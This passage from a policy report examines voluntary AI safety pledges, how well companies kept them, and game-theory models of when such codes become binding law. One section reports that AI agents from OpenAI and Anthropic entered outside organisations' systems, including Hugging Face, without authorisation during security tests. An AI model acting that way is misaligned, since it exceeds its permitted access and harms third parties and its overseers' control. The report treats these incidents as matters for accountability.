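The clause also does not require anyone to shut anything down. It sets no level of danger at which a developer must act and does not name anyone who could order a shutdown. In the Seoul commitments, by contrast, companies promised to stop if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds. A company that signed both texts has made that promise too, but the Paris Call's new signatories have promised only to have a way to shut systems down.

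#### Standards set by national authorities

The strictest sentence in the Paris Call commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This compliance must last throughout a model's life, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation.

How much this requires depends on what national authorities have done. The United States has no federal authority that sets compulsory safety standards for frontier models, so the sentence adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic must do at home. The phrase doesn't match the EU's system well, because the Commission rather than national authorities supervises general-purpose models. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the list of participants included no official EU representatives. A national authority could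 still "recognise" the European code, and the sentence would then require something.

This design makes the Paris Call easier to sign because no government has to accept another's rules. But a company's duties could differ from country to country, and in some countries it might have none. If governments later wrote or recognised similar standards, the signatories would already have publicly promised to follow them. The clause could then become more precise without anyone renegotiating the declaration.

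The published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ slightly in a way that bears on how firmly governments meant it. The Élysée and Dutch pages list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian page omits the word.

#### CeSIA's objection and Macron's plans

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, responded that the declaration "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc's article points out that it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA had wanted such limits for some time. In its recruitment notice *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, it says it initiated and coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to *Civil society*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, that appeal asked governments in September 2025 to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do.

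CeSIA is right about the text of the Paris Call, which contains no limit on what a model may be able to do, no deadline and no penalty. Its signatories might answer that governments need a common way of measuring risk before they set a common limit, because they cannot enforce a threshold that each of them measures differently. That is a fair reason to work on measurement first, but the declaration does not commit them to setting limits afterwards.

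Macron seems to want more than a declaration. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said that France would back European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. He called the current work "the beginning" of regulation for frontier AI. He also announced in the interview a separate charter on children, under which companies would accept an audit of their models before children could use them. The French presidency said the charter should inform national and European legislation.

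### One promise in five texts: outside testing

The promise to let outsiders test a model appears in all five texts, so comparing its wording shows what happens to a pledge as it spreads between countries.

| Text | Words used | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming" | Have outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" | Use independent testers, if it follows the code |
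| Seoul, 2024 | "internal and external evaluations as appropriate" | Consider outside results where it thinks this appropriate |
| EU code, 2025 | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Make sure such evaluators test models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| Paris, 2026 | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators under this condition |

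The White House pledge included a short, fairly firm promise that outsiders would take part in the testing, but it did not specify how independent they had to be. The G7 version added the word "independent", but it was a request to companies rather than a promise by them.

The Seoul wording is weaker than either. Companies said their risk assessments "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and elsewhere they promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". A developer could keep the second promise by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators. However, the Seoul text added companies' home governments to the possible evaluators, and government evaluation became more practical as countries opened public testing institutes.

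The European code has the firmest version. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions are specific enough for a regulator to check, since a company that used the second would have to show that it had searched.

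The Paris Call is looser still. Besides the condition in the table, it limits outside evaluation to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives evaluators little access could argue that this is its existing practice. The separate sentence on national standards calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without that limit, but it applies only where an authority has set or recognised standards.

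The terms on outside testing therefore became stricter when lawmakers backed the text and looser when governments needed signatures from companies in many countries. The looser Paris wording makes less practical difference for Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which have also signed the European code. Where the code's safety chapter applies to their models, they have already accepted the stricter terms in Europe. But a government outside the EU that copied only the Paris wording would get a much weaker commitment to outside testing.

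### From a promised framework to a legal duty

The promise to publish a safety framework has come closer to becoming law than the promise to allow outside testing. Anthropic published its first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In the Seoul commitments, companies jointly promised to publish them, and researchers have since scored how well companies kept that promise. Three laws now contain similar provisions, but this does not prove that legislators copied the pledge.

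California's connection is the best documented. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

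The law's findings state that major developers had established the "publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice", but that reporting has to be mandatory because not all developers report enough. The legislature therefore deliberately made a voluntary practice compulsory. The findings do not name the Seoul commitments, and Seoul cannot have been the only source. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced an earlier bill that required a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California's law seems to derive from the companies' own policies, which the Seoul commitments also drew on.

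SB 53 makes companies' safety commitments binding but changes their content much less. A company still decides how to assess risks and which thresholds to use. But once it publishes a framework, it must follow it and may not make materially false statements about doing so. This fills part of the gap in the Federal Trade Commission's powers, because California does not have to show that a broken promise misled consumers. The law also requires at least the largest developers to publish a framework.

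Outside testing did not become mandatory in the same way. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a company that makes very little use of them can comply by saying so.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act drew mainly on California's law, so its link to the companies' pledges is indirect. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and announced that it "builds on California's recently adopted framework".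 It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act resembles the Seoul pledge but did not come from it. Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, five months before the summit. Unlike the pledge, the Act does not require developers to publish a safety framework. It does owe something to earlier international work. Its preamble says that "international approaches" had identified risks such as misuse and loss of control, but does not name any text. Article 56 also required the code of practice to take such approaches into account. Drafting of the code began in autumn 2024, after most leading developers had made the Seoul pledge.

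The resulting code requires developers of models with systemic risk to adopt a safety framework and give it to the Commission. They must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so European regulators see more than the public does. In California, the public can read what the companies publish, but no regulator approves it. A company operating in both places needs one document that satisfies both systems, which may align its conduct across countries more than a declaration would.

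### The treaty that states negotiated separately

The Council of Europe's convention on AI did not originate in company pledges. In 2019 a committee began studying whether a treaty was feasible, and formal negotiations ran from 2022 to 2024. The Council's members negotiated with the EU and non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan. Companies and civil society groups could observe the wider process, but the governments excluded them from the drafting group.

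Its subject also differs. The negotiators started from human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and their text covers matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge a decision that involved AI. It contains no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, no duty to publish a safety framework and no shutdown mechanism.

The convention has moved much more slowly than the pledges. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before companies announced the Seoul commitments. Those commitments applied at once, and companies were to publish their frameworks within nine months. By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, and it was still not in force.

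Some governments, including Norway and Canada, have signed both the Paris Call and the convention. Norway signed the convention on its opening day. Canada signed it during the Paris summit of February 2025, and BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that it had signed "an international treaty". Neither country had ratified the convention by late October 2026, nor had the United States, which signed it under President Biden in September 2024.

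## Have companies kept their AI safety pledges?

Companies have kept some of their AI safety pledges, broken a few, and worded many so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether they were kept. A pledge that companies ignore is unlikely to work better if governments copy it into an international agreement.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The most thorough compliance study covers the oldest list of pledges, the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made them. They used the wording of the eight commitments to define 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point if the researchers found evidence in its own publications, from before the end of 2024, that it met the indicator,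 and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The full team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Companies did best where they had a commercial reason to act. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five reported their safety evaluations, and eight showed that outsiders had taken part in red-teaming. Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a channel for sharing non-public information with the government. Labelling AI-generated images and sound had the highest average score, 92%, but that figure overstates the industry's performance because companies that made no such models usually got full marks.

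Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, and at least ten scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, because they list Palantir at zero in one place and at 100% in another. Both figures are lower than the average for any other item.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and a firm that described its defences in detail could help thieves. Some of the low scorers also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore an estimate of how much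 compliance companies could publicly show, and their actual compliance may be higher or lower.

The researchers also disagreed with some companies about what the promises meant. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. The White House had given nobody the authority to settle such disagreements.

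### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the promised safety frameworks were due by the February 2025 summit. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

Of the 20 companies that had signed by August 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that among the others, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. About eight signatories were therefore more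 than a year late. This is the clearest broken promise on record, since anyone can check whether a document exists.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the pledge to fulfil. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria for good risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted each of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores. Many commitments were too vague for the assessors to tell whether a company had kept them.

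These scores cover what companies wrote, and there is much less evidence about what they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because standardised external audits don't exist. It adds that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use.

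### The latest safety index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Up to 3 June 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

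| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes, as Zhipu AI |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral AI | F | F | Yes |

The index measures how safely the experts think a company operates, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that promised little could keep every promise and still fail. Only a few indicators concern voluntary commitments, and the experts themselves decided how much weight to give each one. The institute also has its own agenda, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

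The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

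Anthropic's retreat from its safety pledges is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first frontier safety framework. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards at each one. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

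Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

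The company also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The new policy divides the old promises into two lists. Anthropic will do some things whatever its rivals do, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The stronger measures are only recommendations for the industry as a whole. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and a safety "roadmap", whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Outside experts must review a risk report only in certain circumstances. Williams and Freund consider those circumstances narrow and say that Anthropic will in effect be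 "grading its own homework".

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how one reads the old policy. A footnote had allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The 2023 version limited this exception to an extreme emergency, and the second version, in October 2024, broadened it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledges that readers could easily get the impression that the old policy was a binding commitment. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They still came to see the change more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

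The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise to stop if a model's risks exceeded its thresholds. Anthropic could answer that it sets those thresholds itself, but a promise to stop at a limit means little if the company can redefine the limit when it becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI has also made its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025 to say that it might release a high-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Both companies' reasoning supports an agreement that binds every developer, because a company that fears losing ground by stopping alone has less reason to worry if its competitors must stop too. It also suggests that, without such an agreement, governments should not expect companies facing competition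 to keep a promise to pause.

The policy kept changing after February, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A company may need to revise its rules that often, but a government that copied the text in March would have had an outdated version by the summer.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute was about when it reported safety tests. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which developers usually report these tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics said this broke the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul promises on public reporting.

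Google's head of product for Gemini said in early April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already tested the model. By then Google had made the model available to all its free users. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a 17-page document with specific results on 28 April. That document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

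In August, 60 British parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute. Google also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it had given the model to the British institute only after the public release.

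Google has a reasonable defence on timing, since the Seoul text commits companies to report publicly on their models but sets no deadline. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because the signatories also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls Google's silence on this an explicit violation, but claims only that the late report broke the "spirit" of another promise. Google answered five months after the release, under pressure from parliamentarians and journalists.

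Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". TIME reported in late August 2025 that xAI had still published none for Grok 4, released in July. Each company decided for itself which models the promise covered and when a report was due.

### The incidents of summer 2026

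In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during the companies' own security tests. The incidents were therefore a direct test of the companies' internal controls.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that agents from its own test were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day.

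Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest breach more than three months after it happened.

Neither company seems to have plainly broken a pledge, though both arguably fell short of the pledges' purpose. In the White House commitments, companies had promised to test what their models could do with tools and to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities, but not to keep a model under test away from other people's systems or to report an incident to anyone by a particular date. The Seoul commitments left each company to judge whether a risk had become intolerable. The Accord's passage on unintended hacking came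 afterwards, and even that says only what controls companies "should" have.

### What the pledges changed

The pledges have still had some success. Before September 2023 no AI company had published a frontier safety framework, but by 2025 twelve had. Safety reports became so common that parliamentarians protested a three-week delay. Outside evaluators also gained access they had no legal right to demand. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers later drew ideas and some wording from the companies' frameworks, most clearly in California.

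Anthropic says its policy's requirements led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy worked, but the new safeguards and the rival frameworks do exist.

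It is harder to know how much of this the pledges caused, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without them. Companies might have published safety reports anyway to reassure customers or prepare for regulation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that first signed the White House list averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Early commitment may have led to better behaviour, but the researchers think it more likely that the promises already suited the first group's business.

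Comparing signatories with other companies does not settle the question either. Mistral AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored slightly lower in the Future of Life Institute's index than DeepSeek, which did not sign. Nine companies are too few for a reliable comparison, and they differ in size, country and the laws that apply to them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, about six months after making a pledge, what they did for each commitment and whether they did anything differently because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, though such a list does not show which actions the company would have taken anyway.

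## When do voluntary codes become binding international rules?

A voluntary code needs no enforcement if every party does best by keeping it. Enforcement matters when each party wants the others to keep the code but would gain by breaking it itself. Theories of international cooperation start from this distinction, which may also help explain why AI companies kept some pledges and abandoned others.

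### Rules that enforce themselves and rules that do not

The standard size for shipping containers needs no inspector to enforce it, because a port whose cranes fitted only an unusual size would lose business. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each party gains by using the same rule as the others. The parties may disagree over which rule to adopt, since a company whose own method becomes the standard avoids the cost of switching, but once they have settled on one, nobody gains by departing from it alone.

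A promise to delay risky products works differently because developers face a prisoners' dilemma. If all of them delay, none loses ground, but each gains by releasing its product whatever its rivals do. All would still be better off if everyone kept the promise than if everyone broke it.

People are not always as selfish as the theory assumes. In *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, Kolstad (2014) describes an experiment in which two players each earned 2 if neither cooperated. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player earned 1. When mutual cooperation paid each player 4, 15% cooperated. The rate rose to 45% when the payment was 5 and to 70% when it was 6. Kolstad cautions that results for individuals may not apply to countries. They may not apply to companies in fierce competition either.

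The economist Scott Barrett argues that governments should make more use of coordination. His paper *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) observes that many environmental treaties urge states to act in the common interest and some have states punish free riders, but only a few coordinate what states do. Elsewhere he describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

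Most of the Accord's promises contain some of each situation.

| Promise in the Accord | What a company gains by matching the others | What it could gain by doing less |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on standards | Shared terms and test methods | Little, until a standard becomes expensive to meet |
| Internal controls | Threat reports that other firms can use | An earlier release |
| Internal team | Staff who can compare methods with their counterparts | Lower costs and fewer internal objections |
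| External auditor | One audit that customers everywhere accept | A lenient auditor and fewer delays |
| Board committee | A structure that investors recognise | More freedom for managers to overrule bad news |

Homeland Security News Wire points out that the companies used the word "will" only for the meetings on standards. That promise is the closest to pure coordination. They chose weaker wording where a company could gain by doing less than its rivals. The pledges do not include a promise to slow down, which would create the clearest prisoner's dilemma.

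### Barrett's model with numbers

Barrett also modelled how many parties would join an agreement that no higher authority can force on them. He published the first version in 1994. A simpler version, which Kolstad traces to Barrett's 1999 work, uses only arithmetic.

Each of N parties can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises every party's payoff, including its own, by b. Because b is less than c, no party gains by cooperating alone. Because Nb is more than c, all of them gain if everyone cooperates. When k parties cooperate, each of them gets kb − c and each outsider gets kb. With N = 20, c = 10 and b = 3, the payoffs are as follows.

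| Parties cooperating | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All 20 together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 200 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 250 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 | 950 |
| 20 | 50 | no outsiders | 1,000 |

The parties first decide whether to join, and the members then decide together whether to cooperate. Each member that cooperates loses c = 10 and gives every member, itself included, b = 3. Three members would each lose 1 overall by cooperating, so they would do nothing. Four would each gain 2, so they would cooperate. The stable group size is the smallest whole number k for which kb is at least c, which here is 10/3 rounded up, or 4.

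VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* explains that an agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. An agreement with four members meets both conditions. If one member left, the other three would stop cooperating, and its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 12 to 5. A group of five would therefore shrink, because a member could leave and regain the higher payoff while the other four kept cooperating.

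The stable group therefore produces a total gain of 200, a fifth of what full cooperation would produce. Each party would get 50 under full cooperation, but a party that left would get 57, because it would save its cost of 10 and lose only the benefit of 3 from its own contribution. If exclusion cost the departing party at least 7, it would gain nothing by leaving, and full membership would be stable.

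The exclusion cost may depend on how many parties have joined. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.5 per member. With four members, an outsider loses only 2 and stays out. With fourteen, it loses 7, and beyond that point every remaining party gains by joining. Groups of four and of twenty are then both stable. This fits *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), which finds that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. Governments would still have to gather enough members to pass the tipping point.

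In this model, fewer parties cooperate when cooperation is more valuable. If b is 1, ten parties cooperate and achieve half of the possible gain, but if b is 6, only two cooperate and achieve a tenth of it. Kolstad reports that this inverse relationship holds generally in Barrett's work, though not for every form of costs and benefits.

#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the parties are identical, decide only once and cannot pay one another, and that each new member adds the same benefit. Relaxing these assumptions can change the result. Kolstad cites research in which sufficiently patient parties sustain full cooperation over repeated rounds, provided that members would carry out the punishments they threaten. Payments can also hold a larger group together, especially when some parties benefit much more than others. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International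 Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists based their consensus on small groups on particular numerical forms, and that the result may not hold with a different cost function.

Another assumption is that members keep their word. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* divides enforcement into three tasks: getting states to accept demanding commitments, keeping them in the agreement and making them comply. Barrett's stable group deals with joining and staying, but not with compliance. If members could abandon their commitments at will, those commitments would be what *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* calls "cheap talk".

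The assumption that parties are identical is clearly wrong for AI, because a few countries host most of the developers of frontier models. A small group could therefore cover much of the danger if it included those countries, but very little if it left them out.

The assumption that benefits rise steadily with each party that cooperates may also be wrong. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the other nineteen might achieve almost nothing by being careful. In the extreme case where nobody benefits unless all twenty cooperate, a party that left would get 0 rather than 57, so it would stay. The dilemma would become a coordination game, but only for parties that believed the danger was that severe.

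### Six conditions for hardening

Researchers have not agreed on the conditions under which a voluntary code becomes binding, but six follow from the model or recur in work on soft law. A self-enforcing standard may need little more than an organisation to draft it. A rule that parties would gain by breaking probably needs most of the six conditions.

#### A visible, shared harm

Governments and companies rarely pay to prevent a harm unless they have noticed it and see it as shared. If one firm's accident frightens every firm's customers, its rivals have a reason to care how that firm behaves. *Earth stewardship* notes that a crisis can also move some leaders to act without waiting for others.

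In the worked example, an accident might raise each party's estimate of b from 3 to 6. The gain from leaving full cooperation would then fall from 7 to 4, so a smaller exclusion cost would be enough to keep parties from leaving. If b rose above 10, each party would cooperate even if no other party did.

The AI incidents of summer 2026 affected several organisations but were hard to detect. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that companies discovered virtually all of them after the fact, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the targeted organisations never noticed. Bank regulators had nevertheless begun to act on AI cyber risk months before the Accord. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven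 attacks, but its authority over banks does not extend to AI developers.

#### A backstop

A backstop is a public authority that can impose rules or penalties if self-regulation fails. Companies have more reason to keep a code if the alternative is a stricter law. In a summary of its article *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration saw the same need at the time and followed the pledge with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

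The threat of a law does not by itself stop companies from free riding. A company that gains 7 by breaking the code would comply if its breach raised the chance of a law costing it 35 by more than 20 percentage points. In an industry of many firms, one breach may hardly change that chance, so each firm may rely on the others to satisfy the regulator. The threat works better when there are few companies or when the authority can penalise only the offender, as liability law does. According to Baker Botts, the White House task force is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

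No public authority has similar power over states, so an international code has to rely on backstops in each country. It may be weakest where a government does not want to use them.

#### An exclusion cost

If states can benefit from an agreement without taking on its obligations, they need another reason to join. *Earth stewardship* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its threat to restrict trade with states that did not join.

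Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that to deter a breach, the penalty must at least equal what the offender gains from it. The minimum penalty therefore depends on that gain rather than on the harm to the other parties, which may be much larger or smaller.

Members must also be willing to impose the penalty, which usually hurts them too. A country that shut out a leading AI model would deprive its own firms of it. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A non-member that expects members to drop the penalty after a few months has little reason to join.

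#### Verification

Verification helps parties detect breaches, which they must do before they can respond. It also reassures a company that would keep a costly promise if it knew its rivals were keeping theirs.

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters violations even without sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Japan built the cruiser Atago 20% larger than it announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. American officials knew about or suspected some of them, but domestic politics prevented an effective response.

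An experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg supports the same caution. Players set a collective target, pledged contributions and then decided how much to give. Players whose pledges were reviewed by the others set higher targets and pledged more, but they did not contribute more. If AI companies behaved the same way, reviewing their pledges would lead them to promise more without making their models safer.

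#### An organisation with a mandate to draft

Someone has to turn a promise into text that an inspector or judge can apply, and then revise it as the technology changes. A permanent organisation makes each round of negotiation easier. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example. Its committees and dispute panels give states a standing forum to interpret, apply and add to the rules they have agreed.

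An organisation with a mandate can sometimes develop rules faster than states could agree on them individually, while governments may ignore even a good text from an organisation without one. Guzman and Meyer argue that states give international institutions such as courts authority to shape the law partly to avoid needing each state's consent to every rule. The companies behind the Accord can draft standards, but they cannot commit any government to use them.

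#### Leading companies that want their rivals bound

A company that already pays for a safeguard has a reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. In the worked example, each of the four cooperating parties gets 2, while each outsider gets 12. If a law bound the other sixteen, each of the four would get 50. Such companies can offer a government technical knowledge and political support. Because they already use the safeguard, they also weaken the objection that nobody could meet the rule.

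Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, which gives them an interest in a common rule, though not necessarily a strict one. A leading company may prefer a rule it already complies with, or one that smaller firms cannot afford to follow.

### Does soft law lead to treaties?

Many lawyers regard soft law as a step towards treaties because governments can agree on it quickly, see how it works and build support for a binding text. According to Shaffer and Pollack's survey of this literature, scholars who study how states form their interests also value the process itself, because officials who meet regularly under a nonbinding text may develop common norms and come to see the problem as shared.

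The same advantages can make a treaty less likely. Soft law is easier to negotiate, restricts governments less and harms their reputation less if they break it. A government that already has these benefits may see no reason to accept a legal duty, and a company may offer a code to persuade legislators that they need not act. Abbott and Snidal (2000) take a middle position in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describing soft law as sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but often preferable for its own sake.

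Governments can also use soft law against binding rules they dislike. Shaffer and Pollack illustrate this with the US-EU dispute over genetically modified food, in which each side promoted rules in whichever international bodies favoured its position. They expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree about who should bear the burden. Weaker states can also resist by turning to other forums or failing to carry out what powerful states have agreed.

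If they are right, agreement among the main AI powers matters more than the wording of any pledge. The United States and China have not signed the Paris Call, so it may be more likely to become one of several competing texts than the first draft of a treaty. It could still influence the countries that signed it.

People remember the voluntary codes that became law and forget those that governments let lapse, so the history is easy to misread. A fair test has to include codes that stayed voluntary and distinguish codes that caused later law from those that merely came before it.

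### Why high compliance can mislead

Good compliance with voluntary rules might seem to show that enforcement is unnecessary. Chayes and Chayes, and other scholars in what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, found that states generally keep their agreements even though nobody punishes breaches. They blamed most failures on ambiguous rules, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic change, and recommended clearer procedures, assistance and transparency.

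Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but dispute the reason. States choose which agreements to make, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break. Compliance can therefore be high simply because the commitments are easy, so the compliance rate alone doesn't show whether an agreement changed what states do. The useful measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

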